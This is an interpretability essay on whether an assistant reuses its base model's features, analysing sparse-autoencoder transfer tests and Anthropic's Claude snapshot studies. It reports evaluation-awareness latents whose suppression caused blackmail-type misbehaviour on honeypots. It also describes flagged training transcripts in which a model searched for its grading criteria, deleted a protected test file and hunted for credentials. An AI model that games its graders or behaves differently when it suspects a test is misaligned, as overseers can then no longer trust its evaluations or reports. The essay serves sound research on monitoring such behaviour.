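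*Bits That Count* applied this measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. The pattern also held for reasoning models.

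These measurements support the view that much post-training brings out what the model already contains. They are also easier to apply to heavier training than judgements about whether a feature looks new. But Donoway and colleagues state that EDL does not measure information in representations. A low value shows that the starting model had little to learn, which makes a large set of new features unlikely, but a high value could come from new features, new connections between old ones, or a long list of facts.

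### Whether reuse declines as post-training grows

Marks and colleagues expect the case for reuse to weaken over time. One of their reasons for believing in persona selection is that post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. For example, a base model can write good code but often writes worse code because that is the likelier continuation of the document. They say it is very poorly understood how far this holds in general. They also think that massively scaling up post-training would create more opportunities for goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any persona.

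Their other reason is that adapting an existing persona is an easy way to satisfy the training objective, and here they are less sure that scale matters. The kind of task may matter more. The pre-training text shows people answering questions and writing code, but not interpreting genomic data directly or running hundreds of factories at once. Training on tasks like the latter might favour mechanisms that are not based on characters. However, each generation of pre-training data contains more text about earlier AI assistants, which gives later base models a more developed assistant persona to adapt.

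Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues write that, intuitively, their model did not seem to have become worse at predicting assistants' behaviour. This is an impression, not a measurement, and it concerns behaviour rather than features. Behaviour can change while features stay the same, as the backtracking example illustrates, and new features could support behaviour that still looks like a familiar character's.

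The published steering experiments also cover a limited range of models. The largest have 32 billion parameters, and most of the reasoning models were distilled. The search methods are also more likely to find reuse, because the researchers looked for recognisable steps such as backtracking and checking, which people also write down in ordinary text. A mechanism that arose during reinforcement learning and had no counterpart in human writing would be less likely to form its own category or receive a label.

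## Tracking features through the training of Claude models

The developer of a commercial assistant can study snapshots, which are copies of one large model from successive points in its training. Outside researchers seldom see these. In September 2025, Anthropic began reporting comparisons between snapshots of its Claude models. It trains one SAE, applies it to several snapshots, and looks for latents whose activation has changed. Marks and colleagues cite the first of these reports as evidence that SAEs transfer from a pre-trained model to its post-trained version.

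### The features that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The report is section 7.6 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained the SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training, but does not state what text it used. The dictionary probably had at least a million latents, since one is numbered 1,016,802.

The researchers then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. On several sets of text, they averaged each latent's activation over all tokens and ranked the latents by how much this average rose. Four of the sets tested for misbehaviour. One set, "synthetic honeypots", contained invented scenarios that gave the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The other three concerned blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. A language model labelled most of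 the latents, and people labelled a few of special interest. These labels were based on the text that activated a latent most and the output tokens that its direction made more likely.

Anthropic singled out four latents related to fake or artificial content. The table shows their rank among the latents that grew most. A dash means the latent ranked below tenth.

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
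|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The third latent fires on discussions of AI safety and on text from related websites such as LessWrong. In Anthropic's interpretation, the model increasingly represented these scenarios as artificial, which the company calls evaluation awareness.

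The four latents fill only 10 of the 40 places in the top-ten lists. Many of the other latents are mundane, including one for colons after field names in structured data, which appears in three of the four lists. So the rankings don't show that evaluation awareness was the main change. The honeypot result is the cleanest because Anthropic measured activations on the prompts alone. For the other three sets, it included the model's answers, where a latent for fake content might fire simply because the model had just called the scenario a test. But the honeypots closely resembled scenarios from Claude's training, and the model may have learned to recognise that kind of scenario.

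The latents' activations hardly changed on documents like those used in pre-training. They changed a great deal on ordinary chat questions, but mostly for latents that represent conversation formatting. Minder and colleagues found a similar concentration on template tokens with their crosscoder. If post-training mainly changes activations in conversations, tests on general text, such as the paired-token test, will miss much of the drift.

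Some latents also became less active. On the honeypot tests, the most notable were a latent for mystical and often harmful AI characters and another for jailbreaks that describe a misaligned AI. Anthropic reads this as a sign that training suppressed alternative personas, as the persona selection model would predict. On questions about the model's opinions, a latent for an AI reflecting on itself fell most.

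Anthropic also compared the models without using a dictionary. Its method exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for the next token:

s_amplified = s_final + α (s_final − s_earlier)

Setting α = 0 gives the final model, and setting α = 1 adds the whole change from the earlier model a second time. On the honeypots, amplification made the model call the scenario a test more often, and in many cases sooner. This supports the view that training had moved the model's behaviour in that direction, but it can't show which features were responsible.

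### Suppressing the features

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Anthropic steered the model against 14 directions. Ten were SAE latents, including the four in the table. The other four were differences between the activations on paired prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario.

Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the scenario a test in over 80 per cent of 100 honeypot prompts and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, usually in 0 to 5 per cent of cases and at most in 8 to 9 per cent. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of cases without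 steering. Suppression caused no misbehaviour in the financial crime scenarios.

These directions therefore have some causal role, but they explain little of the model's ordinary variation. In 1,000 unsteered honeypot runs with the earlier snapshot, the four latents' activations only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned, even among answers that did not mention a test.

Anthropic argues that growth in the "fake or suspicious content" latent probably explains part of the decline in misbehaviour on such tests, because suppressing the latent can cause misbehaviour. This is reasonable, but estimating how much the growth explains would require knowing that the latent had the same effect throughout training. The same interventions caused considerably more misbehaviour in the earlier snapshot, in some cases more than Claude Sonnet 4 showed. The directions' effects may have changed,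 or the earlier snapshot may have been easier to make misbehave because it already did so occasionally.

### What the stability check covers

The only evidence on transfer in section 7.6 is Anthropic's statement that the SAE transferred well to other snapshots, with stable reconstruction error and sparsity. Anthropic gives no figures for either measure and does not compare the SAE with one trained on the other snapshots. The tests on Mistral showed that how good a transfer looks can depend heavily on the measure.

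The more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't include a base model. The SAE came from a post-training snapshot, so its dictionary may include directions that earlier post-training created. Marks and colleagues may know of unpublished tests on Claude's base models, but the section they cite is evidence only of stability within post-training.

Anthropic suggests that the ability to recognise tests may have been present near the start of post-training, and that later training made it more salient. This would be a form of reuse, but the feature could have come from either pre-training or the first part of post-training.

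Comparing snapshots also assumes that each latent kept its meaning, which the stability check does not test. Suppose the latent for fake content fires with strength 2 on 5 per cent of tokens, for an average activation of 0.1. The average doubles if the strength rises to 4 on the same tokens, or if the latent starts firing with strength 2 on another 5 per cent of tokens that have nothing to do with fake content. The latent would rise equally far in the ranking in both cases, but in the second its label would be wrong for half the tokens on which it fires.

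### Monitoring during reinforcement learning

Anthropic has continued to use SAEs in this way. It listed SAE features among its practical tools for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, and it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The fullest account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The SAE for that model again came from a post-training snapshot, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

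This time Anthropic used the latents to monitor training while it was under way:

1. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and used them to find matching latents.
2. Researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript.
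3. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed the uninteresting ones. The researchers then reviewed the most worrying clusters themselves.

In one flagged transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task left it without the tool to do so. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing fired as the model considered emptying the files instead. Anthropic sometimes fixed the problems it found, but says it never used the latents' activations as a training signal. Anthropic also applied this procedure to Claude Opus 4.7.

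The uninteresting clusters included transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept, or was writing fiction about a character who had it in mind. So a single latent can fire both for the assistant's own behavior and for other people's, as Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. This makes a latent easier to label from ordinary text, but someone has to read the transcript to know what an activation refers to.

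A dictionary can also lack a latent for a concept that researchers need to monitor. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. A second tool, a model trained to describe activations in words, produced descriptions of a possible grader on about 10 per cent of tokens. Anthropic found no SAE latent for this concept. It suspects that the SAE was too small, although it also warns that the verbal descriptions can contain invented details. The latent could also be missing because the concept became prominent only after the snapshot that supplied the SAE's training data.

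### Comparisons with the base model

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the final model with the base model on the same text, using emotion and persona vectors instead of SAE latents. The emotion vectors were mostly about equally active in both models, while persona vectors for careful and rigorous thinking were more active in the final model. This resembles feature drift. However, these persona vectors, like earlier ones, probably came from a post-trained model, so the comparison doesn't show that the base model used the same directions.

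Anthropic also compared the behaviour of the base and post-trained models by having both continue transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut off just before the misaligned action. Cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions were more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. Many of these behaviours already occurred in the base model. But the base model was continuing a post-trained model's transcript, which may have pointed towards misbehaviour, so its rates may be a poor guide to how it would behave without such a transcript.

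### Labels that go stale

Anthropic mostly failed to explain these changes in behaviour with particular latents. One reason was that "the causal effects of individual features often changed" over post-training. It also found no clear correlation between how strongly steering a latent affected behaviour and how much that latent's activation had shifted. Anthropic doesn't report how many latents changed or by how much, so the evidence is anecdotal.

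The warning matters because a latent's contribution to a behaviour depends on both its activation and its effect per unit of activation. For example, a hypothetical latent for bypassing security might have an activation of 2 in an early snapshot, with each unit adding 1 to the model's score for the forbidden action, so it contributes +2. By the end of training its activation is 3, but later layers now use it to promote cautious behaviour, so each unit subtracts 0.5 and it contributes −1.5. A researcher who relied on the old effect would wrongly conclude that its contribution had risen from 2 to 3 and that the model had become more dangerous.

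Treating each unit as having a fixed effect is a simplification, as Anthropic found with a latent for unsafe and risky code. It steered this latent in a transcript where Claude Mythos Preview had searched for credentials it was not supposed to have. Suppressing the latent made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the misbehaviour and disapproval of it. The label "unsafe code" therefore describes fairly well what the latent responds to, but it can't be used to predict whether the model will misbehave.

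A label can therefore become inaccurate if the latent starts firing on different text, or if it fires on the same text but has a different effect. Human review of flagged transcripts can catch the resulting false alarms, but not a latent that has stopped firing on the behaviour it once detected, because nothing gets flagged. Researchers can check for changes in firing with a token-by-token comparison on identical text. Checking for changes in effect requires repeating the steering on each snapshot, as Anthropic did for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stage-wise retraining would show whether a latent's direction had moved, but not whether its effect had changed.

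If features' effects often change between snapshots of post-training, they could well change between the base model and the finished assistant, which usually differ more. This weakens the claim that features keep their causal role, even where the same dictionary still reconstructs the activations well. Old labels can still be useful, however. OpenAI's toxic persona latent, which came from a base model, affected GPT-4o much as its label would suggest.

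### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Anthropic ran all these analyses on closed models. Outside researchers can't record Claude's activations and don't have the SAEs or the earlier snapshots, so they can't check the labels, try a different SAE, or find out how many latents changed their effects. They could repeat the method on an open model whose developer publishes snapshots from post-training, though probably not at the same scale. Anthropic could settle the question about transfer without releasing any weights by publishing the FVU and L0 of a base-model SAE on the base model, an early snapshot and the final model, along with the same figures for an SAE trained on each of the three.

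## Control experiments on what a good transfer score proves

Publishing those figures for Claude would show how well its dictionary transfers, but not how to interpret the result. When a base model's dictionary reconstructs an assistant's activations well, this is evidence of reuse only if the dictionary would have done worse on an assistant with many new concepts. Control experiments help to estimate how much worse by applying the same methods to cases where the answer is roughly known in advance, such as a network that has learned nothing or a model that has lost half its weights.

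### How new concepts would change the score

Missing a single rare feature barely changes a dictionary's FVU. If the feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens and carries 5 per cent of the variance on those tokens, missing it adds 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 percentage points, which would raise an FVU of 20 per cent to 20.05 per cent.

For several new features that vary independently, the increases roughly add up:

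increase in FVU ≈ Σ pᵢ sᵢ (1 − cᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is active, sᵢ is its share of the variance on those tokens, and cᵢ is the part of that variance that old directions happen to approximate. Fifty features like the one above would add 2.5 points if the old directions captured none of them. Galichin and colleagues measured about that much when they moved a base SAE to the chat model on conversations. Their result is hard to reconcile with a thousand such features, which would add 50 points, but it is consistent with several dozen. A few dozen new concepts could account for much of what makes an assistant distinctive.

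The test is even weaker on general text such as the Pile. A feature that fires only in the assistant's turns has a pᵢ of zero there, so the score would be the same however many such features the assistant had.

Comparing the base SAE with one trained on the post-trained model should help, but only if the second SAE learns the new features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common, while the rarest could appear as seldom as once in 300,000 samples. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were common.

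Real features tend to occur together, but this simulation leaves that out, so its percentages may not apply to real SAEs. The bias towards common features probably does apply, because a rare feature contributes little to the average error that training reduces. An SAE trained on the chat model could therefore miss the same rare feature as the base SAE. Both would then make the same error on it, and the gap between their scores would be zero.

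Reporting the FVU separately for different kinds of token would be an easy improvement. If the new feature fires only on template tokens, and these make up 1 per cent of the text, it adds 5 points to the FVU on those tokens but only 0.05 points to the overall FVU.

### Similarity from a shared starting point

Post-training starts from the base model's weights and often changes them only slightly. Activations on ordinary text should then stay similar whether or not the model has learned new concepts for conversations. The mathematics version of Mistral, for example, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with its base model on general text. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by a vector with 2 × (1 − 0.96), or 8 per cent, of their squared length. A dictionary that reproduced the base activation perfectly and missed the entire change would therefore have an error of only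 8 per cent. (As a share of the variance the change is larger, because the two activations have a large average component in common.)

Good transfer on web pages is only weak evidence that an assistant reuses its base model's representations. As an invented example, suppose a researcher starts with even odds between reuse and new concepts, and thinks that good transfer on web pages has a 95 per cent chance under reuse and an 85 per cent chance under new concepts. A good result raises the probability of reuse to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or 53 per cent. Good transfer on conversations is stronger evidence, because new concepts ought to be active there. If the chances were 90 and 40 per cent, a good result would raise the probability of reuse to 69 per cent.

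Compressed models show how far a shared starting point can go, since compression alters the weights without teaching the model anything. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights from the main matrices of Gemma 2 2B. Their method gives each weight a score:

score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Wᵢⱼ is the weight, and ‖Xⱼ‖ measures how strong its input is over a sample of text. The weights with the lowest scores become zero, and no retraining follows. Gupte and colleagues then applied an SAE made for the original model and compared it with one they trained from scratch on the pruned model. At layer 12, the results were:

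| Activations | Variance explained, original SAE | Variance explained, SAE trained on pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Attention output | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| Feed-forward output | 63.1% | 75.0% |

In the residual stream, where most of the chat tests took place, the gap is 1.6 points. The same comparison for Mistral's chat model gave 8.3 points. The models and SAE designs differ, so the excess isn't a measure of what chat training added. But a model can lose half of these weights and still keep a residual stream that the old dictionary fits, so good transfer by itself is not a sign that post-training was especially gentle with concepts. (The feed-forward row is less reliable than the others, because the model's loss without any SAE was 5.06 in one run and 3.13 in the other, when it should have been the same.)

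In the residual stream, the original SAE raised loss by 0.11, compared with 0.17 for the retrained one. Qwen 1.5 showed the same reversal, with the base SAE ahead on loss but behind on explained variance. Since the reversal also appeared after pruning, which adds no concepts, chat training may not be its cause in Qwen. The newly trained SAEs may have been worse in both cases.

Gupte and colleagues also pruned the SAE itself. Removing a quarter of its weights left the explained variance in the residual stream at 86.7 per cent, and removing half lowered it to 82.8 per cent. Since explained variance didn't change when a quarter of the weights were removed, it is unlikely to show whether a few concepts are missing.

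Pruning shows what score to expect when a model has learned nothing new. A model that has certainly learned new concepts would be a more useful control. One could train a base model further on a language absent from its pre-training data, then run the original model's SAE on text in that language. If that SAE still scored within a few points of a newly trained one, the swap test could not detect new concepts.

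### Inheritance and convergence

Two models can share features because the second inherited them from the first, or because both learned them independently from similar text. Model stitching helps distinguish these explanations because it compares models that have never shared weights.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired a smaller and a larger model from the same family and ran both on the same text. They then fitted a map from one residual stream to the other:

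h_B ≈ P h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on a token, P is a learned matrix and b is a learned offset. A second learned map goes in the opposite direction, and a penalty during fitting made the two maps nearly undo each other.

With such a map, the first layers of one model can feed the last layers of the other. When the first layers came from GPT-2 small and the last from GPT-2 medium, the loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The combination of Gemma 2 2B and 9B did worse than either model alone, with a loss of 3.28 compared with 2.52 for 2B and 2.36 for 9B.

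The maps can also transfer an SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. One map takes the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, the SAE reconstructs it there, and the other map takes the reconstruction back. Transferring an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to 9B this way raised the FVU from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because the smaller model's dictionary can only reach a subspace of the larger model's activation space.

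Separately trained models therefore have a lot in common, but finding it takes a learned map. A base SAE works in the chat model without one. Independent networks have no reason to put the same concept in the same direction, so a dictionary that fits unchanged must fit because of the shared weights. This is the best argument against the idea that the chat model rebuilt its features from scratch and ended up with similar ones. However, it only shows that the directions were inherited, and post-training could still have given an inherited direction a new use.

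Stitching could also help explain why the base SAE failed on Gemma v1's chat version. If a fitted map between the two versions brought the FVU down to normal, the chat model would have kept the old features and moved them. If the map didn't help, it would be more plausible that the chat model had new features.

A stitched result proves less than an unmapped one because the map is flexible. The matrix from Gemma 2 2B to 9B contains about 8 million learned numbers, so it could pair an old direction with an unrelated new one if both happened to be active on the same text. Averages over a map can also hide failures on particular concepts. Chen and colleagues moved steering vectors that set the language of the answer from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one. For some languages, the moved vectors worked almost as well as the larger model's own, but for others they hardly worked at all.

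### Networks with random weights

Many arguments for reuse rely on labels as well as scores. If people can describe what a latent responds to, it is tempting to conclude that the model learned that concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each:

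- the ordinary trained model
- the model before its first training step
- the trained model with new random weights of the same average size and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors
- a control in which every token received fresh random noise as its input, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It was given passages with some tokens highlighted and judged whether the highlights matched the description. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. The usual reconstruction measures were also fairly similar for the trained and random versions. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

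A random network can produce readable latents because text has a sparse structure. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of directions, x = Fz, where z is mostly zeros. A layer with random weights W turns x into Wx = (WF)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can recover them. Real layers include nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random nonlinear layers also preserve this structure and may increase it.

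However, the latents differed in how abstract they were. In the random models, most latents fired on one token or a few different tokens at every depth, while in the trained model they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open that SAEs on trained models find something of interest, and claim only that average scores can't show this.

Random weights can't explain transfer from a base model to a chat model, because an SAE for the trained network should fail on the random network's directions, WF. But the experiment does suggest that some of the variance in any transformer's activations depends on the token it is reading. That part would transfer even if every abstract concept had changed. Replacing the overall average μ in the FVU with the average activation for each token would remove it. For example, if the variance is 4 and the squared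 error is 1, the FVU is 25 per cent. If the token accounts for half of that variance, the FVU on the remainder is 50 per cent. This stricter measure would show whether the base dictionary transfers on the features that matter for the assistant's character.

Tests that use loss are less exposed to this problem in one respect, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE. Loss recovered is therefore informative only for a trained model, and the studies that found low loss increases were at least measuring something the model had learned.

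### Dictionaries with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and makes the dictionary random instead. In one baseline, each latent's direction stays fixed at a random value while the encoder learns when to use it. In another, the encoder stays random and the directions are free. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting value stays at 0.8 or above. The main comparisons with fully trained SAEs were:

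| Measure | Baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 79% | 85% |
| Score for the latents' descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy when one latent has to detect a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The 79 per cent comes from the soft-frozen baseline, which is only partly random because its directions can move during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting value. Each direction can therefore learn quite a lot, and a dictionary of tens of thousands of them can learn more. But directions that stayed entirely fixed also detected concepts well, matching the trained SAE's 0.70 at one setting, because with so many latents a few will track almost any concept by chance.

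This is a problem for studies that search a large dictionary for the latent that best fits a behaviour. OpenAI steered with 1,000 latents and kept the ones that caused the most misalignment. The editing test learns a mask over many latents, whereas OpenAI's toxic persona result used one latent at a time, so the two aren't closely comparable. The toxic persona latent also fired on villains' speech in documents the search had not used, which a random direction that passed the screen by chance would be unlikely to do. Still, repeating the search with a soft-frozen dictionary would show how much of the effect depends on having learned the right directions.

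These baselines were tested only on the model whose activations they were trained on. The next step is to train one on a base model and test it on the chat version. If a dictionary with fixed random directions lost 2 or 3 points of explained variance, about as much as a learned one, then a small loss would show only that the two models' activations are similar. If the learned dictionary lost much less than the random one, that would be evidence that post-training preserved the learned directions.

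### Different seeds, different latents

Even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then matched the two SAEs' latents one to one to maximise total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired the same two latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

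SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The rarest latents were the least likely to reappear, although many latents without a counterpart had clear descriptions. Larger dictionaries and a larger k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

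A comparison between separately trained base and chat SAEs needs a ceiling, which is the overlap between two SAEs trained on the base model with different seeds. If 27 per cent of latents matched between the base and chat SAEs, and 30 per cent matched between the two base SAEs, post-training would have changed very little. Without the 30 per cent figure, one might conclude that 73 per cent of the features were new.

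The seed can also make agreement look too high. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of the *Gemma Scope* collection that all its SAEs started from the same seed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that directions often stay near their starting values even after the loss has levelled off. Two SAEs with the same starting values, such as those for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, may therefore have matching latents partly because of how they started. The swap test avoids both problems because it uses a single dictionary.

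If several quite different SAE dictionaries fit the base model about equally well, then successfully transferring one of them to the assistant shows that this particular description still works, but not that the model ever used those latents as its own units. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the SAE preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents closely matched the reference's latents. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

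That finding weakens one of the earlier arguments for reuse. Kissane and colleagues repaired Mistral's base SAE with only 5 million tokens, which suggested that its dictionary was already nearly right. But an SAE trained from scratch on the same tokens might have done almost as well, and the repair experiment should have included that control. The comparison isn't exact, because Ghosh and colleagues measured loss recovered, not explained variance.

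The best reply to the seed results is that unstable latents may matter little. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, who found that latents which change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that reappear across seeds. On this account, the model has a stable subspace, and each SAE divides it differently. If so, the assistant reuses the base model's subspace, but the number of shared or new latents within it is partly arbitrary. Methods that compare whole subspaces or average activations, as Lu and colleagues did for character roles, don't depend on how an SAE divides the subspace.

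More data would not necessarily make the divisions agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge to the same latents under several conditions. One condition is that the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and nobody knows whether this holds for language models.

### What the dictionaries leave out

All of these dictionaries miss part of the activations. Even the SAE trained on the pruned Gemma model left 12 per cent of the variance in the residual stream unexplained, and Mistral's own chat SAE left 31 per cent. New concepts could be in the part that both dictionaries miss.

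The base model's dictionary also fails to reconstruct a large part of the base model's own activations, so most of what it misses in the chat model was probably there before post-training. But errors of the same size can have different contents. Researchers could test this by running both models on the same tokens and checking how well the base model's reconstruction errors predict the chat model's. This is worth testing because the part of Gemma 2 2B's activations that a crosscoder failed to reconstruct had a large effect on the model's predictions. Experiments that copy whole activations from one model to the other include the unreconstructed part automatically. Differences of average activations, such as the refusal and truthfulness directions, also include it, but the researcher has to choose the concept in advance.

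SAEs also represent each feature as a direction, but some features may not be directions. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, and an SAE learns one latent for each day. If post-training rotated the circle by one day, the point for Tuesday would move to where Wednesday had been. The base SAE would reconstruct the chat model's activations just as well as before, but every label would be off by a day. Curved features may also explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds because, as Paulo and Belrose suggest, different SAEs could approximate the same curve with different sets of directions.

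A dictionary with enough latents can cover a curve fairly well, so this problem affects labels more than reconstruction. The paired-token test would detect the turned circle, since different latents would fire on the same word. Stitching doesn't require features to be single directions, because a linear map carries the whole circle across. Measures of how much a model learns during training, such as the excess description length used by Donoway and colleagues, don't depend on any assumption about features.

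### Dialogues in the pre-training data

Qwen2.5's losses may be small because its pre-training data included conversations with chatbots. This would not undermine the comparison between stages, because a chat model that uses a feature from its base model is reusing it, even if the feature came from those conversations.

Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Tice and others added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a model's pre-training data, and the post-trained assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect, so text about AI in the pre-training data seems to shape the assistant.

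Such text does limit how far one can generalise. Good transfer in a recent model may be weak evidence about a model with no such text in its pre-training data, or about an assistant that has to behave in ways no earlier chatbot did. A swap test on an older model such as LLaMA 1 or Pythia, whose pre-training data predates ChatGPT, would partly address this. A cleaner experiment would pre-train two small models on the same data, one with dialogues and one without, give both the same post-training, and measure how well each base dictionary transfers. If the model without dialogues had a much larger gap, the good scores of current models would depend on what their developers put in the pre-training data.

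### Features that are easier to interpret

Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, which they call a streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The effect could be large. Suppose that 60 of every 100 features active in the assistant's turns are reused and 40 are new. If researchers can interpret half of the reused features but only a tenth of the new ones, they will label 30 reused features and 4 new ones. Reused features would then make up 88 per cent of the labelled sample but only 60 per cent of all the active features.

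Reconstruction scores are largely free of this bias, because they include a latent's contribution to the error whether or not anyone has interpreted it. They are instead biased towards common features. The experiments on personas, refusal and backtracking are more prone to the first bias, because each began with something people already had a word for.

The chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder were easy to interpret. This is also some evidence against a strong effect, because they should have been hard to label if new features were generally obscure. Still, some of these latents may represent old concepts in new contexts, and the crosscoder could have missed the stranger features.

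The best protection is to measure the effect of features before anyone interprets them, as Minder and colleagues did for groups of latents. A reasoning model after long reinforcement learning would be a harder test of this approach, because its new features, if it has any, are the least likely to resemble something from human text. The share of the effect that comes from latents nobody can label would itself be a result.
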